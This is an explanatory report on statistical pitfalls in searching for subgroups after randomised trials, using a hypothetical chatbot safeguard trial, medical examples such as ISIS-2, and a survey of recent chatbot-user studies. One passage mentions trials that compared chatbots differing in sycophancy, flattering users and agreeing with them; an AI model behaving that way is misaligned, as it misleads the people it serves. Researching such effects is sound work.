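A search also exaggerates the effect in whichever group it singles out. Take 100 groups of 2,000 users in World A, with independent estimates and a standard error of 1.28 points. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard errors above the mean, so the worst-looking group has an expected estimate of

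−2 + 2.51 × 1.28 ≈ +1.2 points

On average, about six of the 100 groups have estimates above zero. The company would conclude that the safeguard raises the rate of harm in those groups, even though it lowers the rate by 2 points for everyone.

(A trial of 40,000 users has room for only 20 separate groups of this size, and the worst of 20 has an expected estimate of about +0.4. But groups that each contain 5% of users share few members if their traits are unrelated, so the figure for 100 such groups is still about +1.1.)

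Researchers call this exaggeration the winner's curse and measure it in different ways. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on experiments with several treatments, distinguishes the gap between the winner's estimate and its true mean from the gap between that estimate and the best true mean among the treatments. In World A both gaps are 3.2 points, because all the groups have the same true mean.

In World B, the group that looks worst may not be the one the safeguard fails. Suppose the safeguard's true effect is +2 points in the group it fails and −2 points in each of 100 other groups. The group it fails has the highest estimate in about 70% of trials, and in those trials its estimate averages about +2.6. In the other 30%, a different group looks worst, and the company investigates people whom the safeguard protects.

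The curse is worst for small groups. If half of the 100 groups in World A had only 200 members, those groups would have standard errors of about 4 points, and the worst of them would have an expected estimate of around +7. A search for the largest effect would therefore nearly always pick a small group. *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (Alam, Kundu and Linero, 2025) describes a related problem in Bayesian methods. The obvious rule of choosing the groups whose effects differ most from the average favours groups whose effects are uncertain. According to the paper, this makes a finding less likely to hold up in a later study.

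### Why honesty does not help

Honesty keeps the search for splits from biasing the estimate in any given leaf, but an analyst can still pick the worst leaf afterwards.

Suppose an honest tree in World A sorts 10,000 estimation users into 20 leaves of 500. Each leaf's estimate is unbiased, with an expected value of −2 points and a standard error of about 2.6. But if the analyst reports the highest of the 20 estimates, the expected value of that reported estimate is about +2.8.

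León and Anderson make the same point about cross-fitting. They consider three ways of finding subgroups, including a causal forest, and conclude that choosing the group with the largest estimate exaggerates the effect whether or not the method has removed bias from its own estimates. Averaging over thousands of trees reduces this exaggeration by making the estimates less noisy, but the analyst still chooses the worst group from noisy estimates.

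### Choices that nobody counts

The standard corrections depend on m, the number of hypotheses, and Benjamini and Hochberg assume that the researchers know all m hypotheses in advance. An analyst who grows a causal forest and tests the one group that stands out may think m is 1. The relevant number is much larger, because different data would have led the analyst to a different group.

The list of groups is only part of the search. The analyst may also choose

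- the outcome, such as any harmful conversation, the number of them, or reports of distress;
- the time window, such as 7, 14 or 28 days;
- the cut-points for age, hours of use and other numerical traits;
- the forest's settings, such as the minimum leaf size or how uneven a split can be;
- the random seed, which decides which users go into which subsample and fold.

Five outcomes, three windows, four sets of cut-points, five settings and ten seeds allow 3,000 analyses, each with its own search through the groups. Most would give similar results, so they don't amount to 3,000 independent tests. But suppose the company corrects for the number of groups, so that each search has a 5% chance of a false finding. Repeating the search for five unrelated outcomes would still raise the chance of at least one false finding to 23%.

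Searching for subgroups can produce a false finding even when the analyst runs only one test. If an analyst sees that harm looks worst above four hours of use a day and puts the cut-point there, the single test that follows should count as a test of every cut-point the analyst might have chosen. The same problem arises when an analyst reruns a forest because the first result looked implausible. Analysts seldom rerun a forest when the result looks plausible, so the errors that remain are mostly plausible ones.

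Alam and colleagues applied several reasonable methods to the same dataset and got very different amounts of variation in the effect. In their experience, the answer is often very sensitive to regularisation, meaning how strongly a method pulls its estimates towards a common value. An analyst who is free to adjust this setting can make the effect look nearly uniform or highly variable. To avoid relying on a single version, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dense random survival forests identify interpretable patient profiles with heterogeneous treatment benefit*, grow forests with many different settings, combine their measures of how similar patients are, and only then look for subgroups. The analyst still has to make the other choices. Growing more trees similarly reduces the influence of the random seed, although the seed still determines the folds for cross-fitting.

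In *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials*, Sherry, Hahn and colleagues (2024) examined 379 large cancer trials that reported subgroup analyses. The trials tested 4,148 subgroup effects, and only one trial corrected for multiple testing. At the 5% level, chance alone would make about 200 of them significant. Trials that failed on their main outcome ran about two more subgroup tests on average than trials that succeeded. This is consistent with some researchers searching harder after a disappointing result, but it doesn't prove that motive. Researchers claimed 101 differences between subgroups, and Sherry and colleagues judged that only two of these claims had definitely or probably avoided arbitrary cut-points.

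*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, recommends that researchers state which subgroups they examined, why, and how many they had specified beforehand. This would give readers a value for m, but only if researchers remember and disclose every analysis they tried, including those they deleted.

### The record in medicine

Medical researchers have searched for subgroups for decades, and the best-known warning about this practice comes from a clearly successful trial. The ISIS-2 group tested aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase in 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. *Randomised Trial of Intravenous Streptokinase, Oral Aspirin, Both, or Neither* (1988) reported that 9.4% of patients who received aspirin died of heart or blood-vessel disease within five weeks, compared with 11.8% of those given a placebo.

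The researchers then divided the patients by star sign. For those born under Gemini or Libra, aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9%, with a standard deviation of 13. For everyone else, it lowered the odds by 28%, with a standard deviation of 5. Dividing the difference of 37 points by its standard deviation of about 14 gives z ≈ 2.7, so the difference would have been significant in an uncorrected interaction test (p ≈ 0.008). But there are 66 ways to choose two star signs out of twelve. With a Bonferroni correction for 66 tests, the p-value would have to be below 0.00076, and it is about ten times that.

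No one believes that star signs change the effect of aspirin, so this result is easy to dismiss. Two other results from the same trial were more plausible. Aspirin seemed not to work in patients with diabetes or in patients who had already had a heart attack, and these differences were about as large as the one between star signs. The researchers rejected both results, partly because aspirin clearly prevented further heart attacks in the second group (38 of 1,454 patients had one, against 66 of 1,483 on placebo). Without such outside evidence, a reader can't tell a plausible false finding from a true one. A search can produce a finding about "young people who live alone" by luck, just as it can for "Gemini or Libra", even though the first sounds more convincing.

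The ISIS-2 group argued that a treatment that works overall probably works in the same direction for most kinds of patient, even if the size of the benefit varies. Their argument requires the trial to exclude patients for whom the treatment is clearly unsuitable, which doctors did before randomisation. A company that gives a reminder to a random half of all its users excludes no one, and nobody yet knows which users it would need to exclude. The argument is therefore weaker for safeguards, especially where researchers have given reasons in advance to expect harm in some group.

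Later trials could settle such disputes, but researchers rarely run them. In a 2017 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Wallach and colleagues collected 117 claims about subgroup differences from the abstracts of 64 randomised trials. Only 46 of the claims were supported by a significant interaction test. Researchers had planned 13 of these tests in advance and corrected one for multiple testing. Other researchers later tried to confirm five of the 46 differences in a new trial or a meta-analysis, and none of the five showed a significant subgroup effect.

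Five attempts are too few to show that subgroup findings are nearly always false. Even if 45% of such findings could be confirmed, five attempts in a row would fail 5% of the time, and some of these attempts may have been too small to detect a real difference. The stronger lesson is that 41 of the 46 findings went untested. The effect was also smaller in every meta-analysis than in the original trial, as the winner's curse predicts.

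Sherry and colleagues describe a subgroup finding that a second trial did not confirm. The ARTIST trial compared chemotherapy alone with chemotherapy plus radiation after surgery for stomach cancer. It found no overall difference in disease-free survival, but the combination seemed to help patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes. The researchers had neither corrected for multiple tests nor run an interaction test. A second trial in such patients found no difference between the treatments.

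Some subgroup findings are true. Li and colleagues describe one involving panitumumab, a drug for advanced bowel cancer that blocks a receptor on the surface of tumour cells. Doctors first used it broadly, but later studies found that it does not work in tumours with certain mutations in the KRAS gene. These mutations keep the growth signal on downstream of the receptor, so blocking the receptor has no effect. A known mechanism and several kinds of evidence supported that finding, whereas a subgroup found by a single causal forest lacks such support.

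### What a larger trial solves

Software companies can often run larger trials than medical researchers can, but the hypothetical trial of 40,000 users is less precise than its size suggests, because precision depends mainly on the number of bad outcomes. ISIS-2 recorded 1,820 deaths from heart or blood-vessel disease within five weeks, and its researchers still thought the trial was too small to identify subgroups reliably. The company's trial has 3,600 users with harmful conversations, only about twice as many.

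In a trial of four million users, a group containing 5% of them would have 200,000 members, and the standard error would fall from 1.28 points to 0.13. In World A, the worst of 100 such groups would have an expected estimate of about −1.7 points, close to the true value of −2, so the company would no longer mistake a protected group for a harmed one. In World B, the failing group would differ from everyone else by about 29 standard errors, so the company would still detect it after any correction for multiple testing.

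Adding users does not reduce the number of false findings at the 5% level, because the difference needed for significance shrinks along with the standard error. It does make the false differences smaller, typically about 0.3 points. The company can deal with these by deciding in advance how large a difference must be to matter.

A larger trial also helps only if the company keeps looking at large groups. With four million users, it can search much narrower ones, such as night-time users under 20 who speak a particular language and joined last month. It could divide the trial into 2,000 separate groups of 2,000 users, each with the same standard error of 1.28 points as before. In World A, the worst of these groups would have an expected estimate of about +2.4 points, about twice the expected estimate for the worst of 100 groups in the smaller trial.

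Large technology companies already know about the winner's curse from their own experiments. *MUSE* (2025) cites work by Lee and Shen on large-scale A/B tests, which are randomised trials of product changes. Lee and Shen examined how a company can overstate its total progress by adding up the estimated effects of only the experiments with significant results.

A larger trial also does not correct classifier errors that can make a safeguard look worse for speakers of one dialect. If these errors shift the result for those speakers by 1 point and the speakers make up 5% of users, the shift is smaller than one standard error in the trial of 40,000 and would usually go unnoticed. With four million users, it is about seven standard errors, which exceeds the Bonferroni threshold for all 2,048 groups.

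## Ways to test a subgroup after searching for it

Suppose a causal forest flags users under 25 who live alone. The company could make three increasingly specific claims: the safeguard's effect varies between users, the users the forest ranks worst fare worse, and users under 25 who live alone fare worse. Researchers have different tests for these claims, and a significant result for a general claim does not support a more specific one.

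### Whether the effect varies at all

An analyst can use a calibration test to check whether a forest's estimates match real differences in effect. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017) proposed the idea in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*. They advise against trusting a machine-learning estimate of τ(x) directly, because the theory behind it needs assumptions that nobody can check. They instead recommend training a model on some users, freezing it, and measuring how well its estimates match the effects in other users. The test works even if the model is poor.

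The grf package includes a version of this test. As Sechidis, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, describe it, the analyst fits the regression

Y − m̂(X) = α(W − e)τ̄ + β(W − e)(τ̂(X) − τ̄) + noise

where τ̄ is the average of the forest's estimates. This is Robinson's regression with an extra term that lets the effect rise with the forest's estimate. In a large sample,

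β = Cov(τ(X), τ̂(X)) / Var(τ̂(X))

In World A, τ(X) is the same for everyone, so β is zero whatever the forest predicts. If the forest gets the differences exactly right, β is 1, and if it doubles them, β is 0.5. If it understates them, β is above 1. For example, if the forest estimates −0.4 points for the group in World B and −2.1 for everyone else, the gap is 1.7 points instead of the true 4.2, and β is about 2.5.

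A β significantly above zero is evidence that the effect varies and that the forest has picked up some of the variation, but it doesn't show which users the effect varies between. If a reminder works better on phones than on computers, β could be significant for that reason alone, even if the apparent failure among young people who live alone is noise. A β near zero is only weak evidence that the effect is uniform. Wager (2024) points out in *Sequential Validation of Treatment Heterogeneity* that a researcher who starts with a poor estimate of τ(x) cannot say anything about heterogeneity.

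### Whether the users ranked worst fare worse

Chernozhukov and colleagues' second tool is the sorted group average treatment effects, or GATES. The analyst

1. splits the trial at random into a training half and a testing half;
2. grows a forest on the training half;
3. uses it to estimate an effect for each user in the testing half, and sorts these users into, say, five equal groups by their estimates;
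4. measures the average effect in each group from the testing half's outcomes;
5. tests whether the effects differ, usually by comparing the top group with the bottom one.

For step 4, Chernozhukov and colleagues use the regression

Y = baseline prediction + Σₖ γₖ(W − e) × 1{user is in group k} + noise

in which γₖ is the average effect in group k. Imai and Li (2022), in *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning*, simply subtract the mean outcomes of the two arms within each group. They also provide a test of whether all the groups have the same effect, and another of whether the true effects rise from group to group in the order the forest predicted.

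Groups this broad can hide a small one. Suppose a forest puts all 2,000 members of the group in World B at the top of its ranking. The worst fifth of 40,000 users then contains these 2,000 people and 6,000 others, and its average effect is

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−2.2) = −1.15 points

The safeguard appears to help the worst fifth of users, although it harms a quarter of them. Sorting users into twenty groups instead of five would isolate the people it harms, but the effect would then jump from −2.2 to +2 exactly at a cut-off. Imai and Li's theorem assumes there is no such jump, and they prove that the theorem can fail if there is one.

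An analyst can then describe the worst-ranked users by their average traits, which Chernozhukov and colleagues call classification analysis. If the failing group is again users under 25 who live alone, about 37% of the worst-ranked fifth are under 25, compared with 16% of the best-ranked fifth. The description is accurate, but it doesn't show that the safeguard fails young users in general. Wager notes that classification analysis describes the estimate rather than validating it.

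The rank-weighted average treatment effect, or RATE, avoids choosing a number of groups. Steve Yadlowsky and co-authors introduced it in a 2021 paper. For each share u of users, the analyst takes the fraction u that the forest ranks worst and measures how far their average effect exceeds everyone's:

TOC(u) = E[τ(X) | the user is among the worst-ranked share u] − τ

The RATE is a weighted average of this curve:

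RATE = ∫₀¹ w(u) TOC(u) du

The two usual choices for the weight are w(u) = 1, called AUTOC, and w(u) = u, called Qini. Dividing the RATE estimate by its standard error gives a statistic that is roughly standard normal when the true RATE is zero.

With a perfect ranking in World B, TOC(u) is about 4 points for the worst 5% of users, 0.8 points for the worst 20%, and zero for all users. The AUTOC is 0.63 points with a standard error of 0.29, a ratio of 2.2. The Qini version is 0.10 points with a standard error of 0.08, a ratio of 1.2. AUTOC has the higher ratio because it puts more weight on users at the very top of the ranking, so it suits a company worried about a small failing group.

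A company that computes many RATEs still has to correct for the number of tests. In *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis*, Murugaboopathy, Alam and colleagues (2026) used RATE to compare two ways of having AI agents collect background text about each experiment's setting. They grew causal forests for 47 pairs of treatments and outcomes from 11 datasets and ran 188 paired tests. Only seven differences between the two methods remained statistically significant after the correction.

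### Whether a named group is different

To claim that the safeguard works less well for young people who live alone, the company needs to test that group. The simplest way is a single interaction test on held-out users, who played no part in the search. Before looking at their outcomes, the analyst writes down the outcome, the time window, and the traits and cut-points that define the group. The analyst then compares the safeguard's effect in the group with its effect in the other held-out users.

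Chance patterns in these users' data could not have influenced the choice of subgroup, however many groups the analyst searched. The test therefore needs no correction for the search to keep the chance of a false finding at 5%. The estimated effect also avoids the winner's curse, provided the company reports it whether or not it is significant.

This protection works only once. If the test fails and the analyst tries again on the same users after moving the age limit from 25 to 23, those users are no longer held out. The test also supports only the claim that the safeguard works less well in the group, not that it does harm there.

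The table compares the tests in World B under favorable conditions. A forest trained on other people's data gives all 2,000 members of the group the same high estimate and gives everyone else a single lower estimate. The company then tests 40,000 new users.

| Test | What a significant result supports | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration test | Effects vary, and the forest has found some of the variation | 84% |
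| RATE, AUTOC weights | Users ranked worst fare worse than average | 59% |
| RATE, Qini weights | Users ranked worst fare worse than average | 23% |
| GATES, worst fifth against best fifth | Users ranked worst fare worse than users ranked best | 21% |
| Interaction test | This named group fares worse than other users | 84% |

Only the interaction test supports a claim about a named group. The calibration test has the same power here because a perfect forest has effectively already identified that group.

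### Why out-of-fold predictions can mislead

Holding out half the users leaves less data for both the search and the test, so an analyst may want to use every user for both. Cross-fitting predicts each user's effect with a forest grown on other users, but a test that pools the results from all the folds still gives too many false findings.

To see why in the simplest case, suppose the company is in World A, has recorded one yes-or-no trait, and splits its users in half. Let a be the trait's interaction statistic in the first half and b the same statistic in the second. Both are noise, but a positive value means the safeguard looks worse for users with the trait.

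If a is positive, a model trained on the first half ranks users with the trait worst, and testing that ranking on the second half gives b. If a is negative, the model ranks them best, and the test gives −b. Swapping the halves gives a if b is positive and −a if b is negative.

If a and b have the same sign, both tests come out positive, and otherwise both come out negative. They always agree, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. An analyst who treats them as independent adds them and divides by √2, which gives a statistic of size

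(|a| + |b|) / √2

For example, if a is 1.4 and b is 1.5, neither is significant alone, but the pooled statistic is 2.05, which passes the 1.96 threshold. The size of the pooled statistic always equals the larger of |a + b|/√2 and |a − b|/√2. These two quantities are independent, and each has a 5% chance of exceeding 1.96, so the real rate of false findings is

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

Cross-fitting works for the expected outcome m because m̂ converges to a stable function as the data grow, and orthogonality makes its remaining errors unimportant. In World A, however, a forest has no true ranking of users to converge to. As Wager explains, the forest's estimates respond strongly to the noise in the training folds, and the folds share that noise. The same concern applies to grf's calibration test, which predicts each user's effect from trees grown without that user and then pools all users.

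### Repeated splits, cross-fitted inference and sequential validation

Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend splitting the data many times. For each split, the analyst trains on one part, tests on the other and records a p-value. The final p-value is twice the median, so the result is significant at the 5% level only if at least half of the splits give a p-value of 0.025 or less.

Doubling the median p-value makes the test valid however strongly the splits depend on one another. For the doubled median to be 0.05 or lower, at least half the splits must have p-values of 0.025 or lower. If there is nothing to find, each split has a 2.5% chance of such a p-value, so on average 2.5% of splits have one. That share can reach 50% in at most one trial in twenty, because 50% in one trial in twenty is enough to make the average 2.5%. For confidence intervals, the analyst takes the median of the lower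 limits and the median of the upper limits. By the same argument, combining 95% intervals this way gives at least 90% coverage.

Imai and Li instead divide the data into folds once and calculate the correct standard error for the averaged results. Their formula accounts for how much the forest would change with different training data and for the precision gained by averaging over folds. This method needs far less computation, but it relies on the machine-learning method becoming stable quickly enough as the training data grow.

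Wager adapts a method by Luedtke and van der Laan, in which the analyst goes through the folds in order:

1. divide the users at random into K folds;
2. train on fold 1 and test on fold 2, which gives the statistic T₂;
3. train on folds 1 and 2 and test on fold 3, which gives T₃;
4. continue until fold K has served as the test set;
5. add up the K − 1 statistics and divide by √(K − 1).

The analyst never tests on a fold that has already helped to train a model. Because the ranking is fixed before the analyst tests it on a new fold's unused outcomes, each statistic averages zero regardless of the earlier ones. This prevents the forced agreement in the two-half example. However, the early forests train on little data, and the analyst never tests on the first fold.

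Wager compared these approaches in simulated trials with 1,000 people, ten covariates and five folds. In one setting, the treatment affected nobody. In the other, it did nothing for half the people, and for the rest its effect rose with one covariate. The test compared the half of people a causal forest ranked highest with the half it ranked lowest. Pooling the folds as if they were independent gave false findings in 9.7% of trials. Taking the median p-value over the five folds, without doubling it, reduced this to 0.2% but detected the real variation only 21% of the time. Sequential validation gave false findings in 5.2% of trials and detected the variation 66% of the time.

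Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025) reran this simulation in *Reply to*, their response to Wager and to Imai and Li, and combined each method with 100 repeated splits.

| Method | False findings, one split | Power, one split | False findings, 100 splits | Power, 100 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool the cross-fitted folds | 8.4% | 81% | 0.8% | 84% |
| Train on two thirds, test on one third | 5.1% | 45% | 0.0% | 41% |
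| Sequential validation with three folds | 4.7% | 63% | 0.03% | 65% |

Pooling is invalid when the analyst uses one split, but it has the highest power and few false findings when the analyst takes the median over 100 splits. Chernozhukov and colleagues don't expect this to hold more generally. The simulated null hypothesis is an effect of zero for everyone, which machine-learning methods learn easily. Sequential validation is the safer choice, and repeating it takes only more computing time.

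Repeated splits also protect against an analyst who tries several random seeds and keeps the most striking result. The reply simulated this with no true effect and five seeds to choose from. Picking the best seed raised the average estimated gap between the two groups from 0 to 0.14 with Imai and Li's method, about one standard deviation of the estimate, but only to 0.03 with the median of 100 splits. The rate of false findings stayed below 5% with both methods (1.7% for Imai and Li's and 0.01% for the median) because both are conservative.

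None of these remedies supports a claim about a specific group. Each split produces a new forest, so "the worst fifth" contains different kinds of people each time, and the median effect over 100 splits is not the effect for any particular group. Imai and Li explicitly define their target as an average over all the training sets the algorithm might have seen. A company can use these methods to show that its forest finds real differences between users, but it must still test the rule it intends to act on.

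### Correcting for the search itself

The company can avoid holding anyone out if it works out how impressive the best finding would look by luck. One way is to simulate trials in which the safeguard works equally well for everyone:

1. estimate each user's risk without the safeguard;
2. draw a new outcome for every user from that risk, lowered by the same amount for everyone who has the safeguard;
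3. run the entire search on the simulated data, including the forest and the choice of group, and record the largest interaction statistic;
4. repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the simulated maximum is at least as large as the real one.

If 20 of the 1,000 simulated searches do as well as the real search, the p-value is about 0.02. This p-value accounts for every step the company programmed, but not for choices an analyst makes by eye. The company also has to decide what "equally well" means, because a safeguard cannot lower a user's 1% risk by 2 percentage points. Li and colleagues also calibrate their forest search's findings empirically, and report that false findings stayed under control in the simulated trials where the effect was uniform.

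Sechidis and colleagues use a permutation test, which needs no model of risk. They compute a score for each person, similar to the one used in the best linear projection. The average score among similar people equals their treatment effect. They then shuffle the scores among people many times, which breaks any link with the covariates, and compare the association between the original scores and the covariates with the associations after shuffling. The largest association over all covariates is the better test statistic if one covariate strongly influences the treatment effect, and the sum of squared associations is better if many covariates influence it moderately.

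Shuffling can produce too many false findings when some users' outcomes vary much more than others', as they will for a rare harm. Suppose 5% of users share a trait and have a 30% risk of harm, everyone else has a 10% risk, and the safeguard does nothing. The high-risk users' scores vary more, but shuffling spreads that variation over everyone. A test of this one trait would then give a false finding about 18% of the time instead of 5%. Sechidis and colleagues acknowledge that unequal variation can make their null hypothesis false even when the effect is the same for everyone, though the test controlled false findings in their simulations.

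Bornkamp, Lu and Bretz (2026), in *Assessment of evidence against homogeneity in exhaustive subgroup treatment effect plots*, avoid this problem. An exhaustive plot shows the estimated effect in every subgroup on a list against the subgroup's size. Small groups scatter widely by chance, so the plot looks like a funnel, and it is hard to tell which outlying points mean anything. Bornkamp and colleagues give each group j the statistic

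Tⱼ = (effect in group j − overall effect) / standard error of this difference

and compare it with the largest |T| that would arise among all the groups if the effect were uniform. They find this by a "wild bootstrap". They subtract the overall effect from each person's score, toss a coin for each person to decide whether to reverse the sign of what is left, and recompute every group's statistic. After several hundred rounds, the adjusted p-value for group j is roughly the share of rounds in which the largest statistic was at least |Tⱼ|. Because all the noise stays with the person it came from, the procedure automatically allows for noisier groups and for overlap between groups.

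The bootstrap was tested on simulated trials with 500 patients and about 3,200 subgroups. When the effect was the same for all patients, its p-values were well calibrated, whereas Bonferroni's were too large. The bootstrap also detected varying effects more often than Bonferroni did. In a further simulation with very unequal noise, a Bonferroni correction that assumed equal noise gave far too many false findings, while the bootstrap remained accurate.

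Bornkamp and colleagues also applied the method to synthetic data modeled on a heart disease trial, with 1,408 subgroups and a measure of inflammation as the outcome. The five most extreme subgroups were all limited to people with a body mass index over 32, and some also had a second criterion, such as no history of gout. The researchers warn that a second criterion that most patients meet may have nothing to do with the difference.

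This method can support a claim about a named group without setting aside any users for a separate test, as long as the company fixes the list of groups before it looks at the outcomes. The list can include groups made by dividing age into thirds, because those cut-points depend only on the users' ages. A causal forest chooses its cut-points using the outcomes, so a group taken from a forest doesn't qualify unless it was already on the list.

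Correcting the p-value doesn't fix the exaggerated effect estimate for the group the search selected. Xinzhou Guo and Xuming He published a bootstrap method for this in a 2021 paper on inference for selected subgroups in clinical trials. In outline, the method raises the other groups' estimates almost to the level of the selected group's, resamples the data, and measures how far the highest resampled estimate overshoots. In the earlier search of 100 groups in World A, the worst group had an expected estimate of +1.2 points. The overshoot would be about 3.2 points, and subtracting it gives the true effect of −2.0 points.

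In 2018, Yuxiang Xie, Nanyu Chen and Xiaolin Shi described methods for online experiments that control the false discovery rate. They built these methods into a tool at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, to detect which groups of users respond differently to a product change and which traits contribute to the difference.

Gui and colleagues search for subgroups and test them on the same people, but hide part of the data during the search. They match each treated person with a similar untreated one and separate the size of the difference in outcome from its sign. If the treatment has no effect, and no unrecorded factor makes one member of the pair more likely to be treated, the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever the size. The analyst can therefore look at the sizes while choosing groups, then use signs held back from the search to estimate how many of the findings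 are false.

The approach fits a chatbot trial poorly. With harm rates of 8% and 10%, both users in about 84% of pairs would have the same outcome, so the difference between them would have no sign. Older methods of this kind also have almost no power unless enough groups have real effects, and the company may have only one failing group. Gui and colleagues reduce this problem with an extra calibration step. Their null hypothesis is also that the treatment has no effect in a group. In World A the safeguard affects every group, so a company looking for harm would have to use the one-sided version.

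### What each strategy would find in World B

Suppose the company lists 100 groups of 2,000 users each, the safeguard fails one of them, and the other 99 do not differ from the average. Assume the 100 interaction statistics are independent. The failing group's statistic has a mean of 4.2 / 1.43 = 2.94 and a standard deviation of 1. Let Z be a standard normal variable.

If the company named the right group before the trial, it needs a statistic above 1.96:

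P(Z > 1.96 − 2.94) = P(Z > −0.98) ≈ 84%

If it tests all 100 groups on all its users with a Bonferroni correction, it needs a statistic above 3.48:

P(Z > 3.48 − 2.94) = P(Z > 0.54) ≈ 29%

If it searches one half of the users and confirms in the other, the failing group's statistic in each half averages only 2.94 / √2 = 2.08. In the search half, this group must beat the largest of 99 noise statistics, which averages about 2.5. With φ for the standard normal density and Φ for its cumulative probability, the chance is

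∫ φ(z − 2.08) Φ(z)⁹⁹ dz ≈ 35%

In the other half, the company tests only the group that ranked worst. If this is the right group, the chance of confirming it is

P(Z > 1.96 − 2.08) = P(Z > −0.12) ≈ 55%

The halves contain different users, so the company can multiply the two chances: 0.35 × 0.55 ≈ 19%.

With four times as many users, every statistic's average doubles. In the full sample it is 5.88, and in each half it is 4.15.

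| Strategy | 40,000 users | 160,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Test one group, correctly named in advance | 84% | almost 100% |
| Test 100 groups on everyone, with Bonferroni | 29% | 99% |
| Search one half, confirm in the other | 35% × 55% = 19% | 93% × 99% = 92% |

All three strategies have at most about a 5% chance of a false finding in World A. Naming the group in advance is by far the most powerful, but only if the company names the right one. Chernozhukov and colleagues argue that restricting an analysis to groups named in advance wastes much of the data researchers have recorded about people.

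Adjusting the split hardly helps. If the company searches two thirds of its users and keeps one third for confirmation, it finds and confirms the failing group about 18% of the time. If it splits the users evenly but tests the five worst groups, the failing group is among them about 65% of the time. Correcting for five tests lowers the chance of confirming it to 31%, so the company finds and confirms it about 20% of the time overall. With 2,048 groups instead of 100, a Bonferroni correction has 10% power, and an even split has about 5%.

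Splitting the data produces a less biased estimate of the difference between the failing group and everyone else. The true difference is 4.2 points, but the estimated difference must be at least 3.48 × 1.43 ≈ 5.0 points to pass the Bonferroni threshold, so the company overestimates the problem every time it detects the group this way. An estimate from the confirmation half averages 4.2 points if the company reports it regardless of significance.

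The independence assumption matters most for the Bonferroni figure, because real groups overlap. If the largest statistic among 100 overlapping groups behaves like the largest among 30 independent ones, the wild bootstrap would set the threshold near 3.1 instead of 3.48, and power would rise from 29% to about 42%. To use the bootstrap this way, the company needs a fixed list of groups or a search that it can program and rerun. If analysts have compared several forests, plotted the results and picked a group that looked plausible, nobody can simulate what they would have done with different data, so the company needs held-out users or a new trial.

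## What trials with chatbot users show about differences in effect

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a trial that randomised a safeguard on a deployed model and then used a causal forest to look for the users it failed. The claim that reminders hurt isolated people seems never to have been tested this way.

The closest evidence comes from eight related trials. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had people talk to ChatGPT by text or voice for four weeks. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) and *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots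 that differed in sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) showed some people a warning about bias before they talked to a chatbot.

The other three trials tested new uses of AI. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for political candidates. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that helps people write stories about how a policy could affect their own lives. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested a chatbot for people recovering from a breakup.

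| Trial | Was the treatment a safeguard? | Model | User traits tested | Differences that survive correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | No | ChatGPT, with special instructions for the voice modes | Daily use during the trial | Three, but the treatment can change this trait |
| Zhao and colleagues | No | ChatGPT and other public assistants | 2 | Age of account |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Similar to one (level of flattery) | GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 with custom instructions | 3 | None |
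| Cheng and colleagues | Similar to one (level of flattery) | GPT-4o with custom instructions | Demographics, personality, use of AI and attitudes to it | None |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Similar to one (a warning) | GPT-4.1 with custom instructions | 6 | None |
| Lin and colleagues | No | Several models with custom instructions | 19 in Canada, 18 in Poland | No corrected test |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | No | GPT-4.1-mini in a research tool | 13 or 17 | Familiarity with the issue |
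| Menzel and colleagues | No | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a research app | 9 | Sex |

Where the researchers gave no corrected result, the last column is based on a correction for the tests they reported.

### Heavy and experienced users

Heavy chatbot users are an obvious group to worry about, and three of the trials reported separate tests of whether effects differed by how much people used the chatbot. In Fang and colleagues' trial, 981 people agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice).

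At the same level of daily use, people who used either voice ended up less emotionally dependent on the chatbot and slightly less lonely than people who used text. But at longer daily use, people who used the neutral voice socialised less (p = 0.003) and used the chatbot more compulsively (p = 0.002) than people who used text.

The trial compared two voices with text, and two kinds of conversation with free choice, on each of four outcomes, which makes 16 possible differences by daily use. Four were significant, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.006. Three would remain significant after Holm's correction, so multiple testing is not the main problem with this finding.

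The main problem is that the researchers measured daily use during the trial, when the treatment had already affected it. People using text averaged 4.4 minutes a day, those using the neutral voice 5.6, and those using the expressive voice 6.2. Heavy users in one arm may therefore be different sorts of people from heavy users in another, as in the earlier example of the harmless reminder.

Fang and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it. A company could use this finding to predict who will have problems, but it does not show that any version of the chatbot affects trusting people differently. Showing that would require comparing the trial's arms among people who were already trusting before it began.

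Zhao and colleagues avoided this mistake by measuring both traits in advance. They asked 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, either for two weeks or, in the control group, for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services. The longer break reduced loneliness by about 0.10 standard deviations compared with the control group. This reduction did not vary detectably with how many minutes a day people had been using AI (p = 0.965), but it was larger for people with older accounts (p = 0.021).

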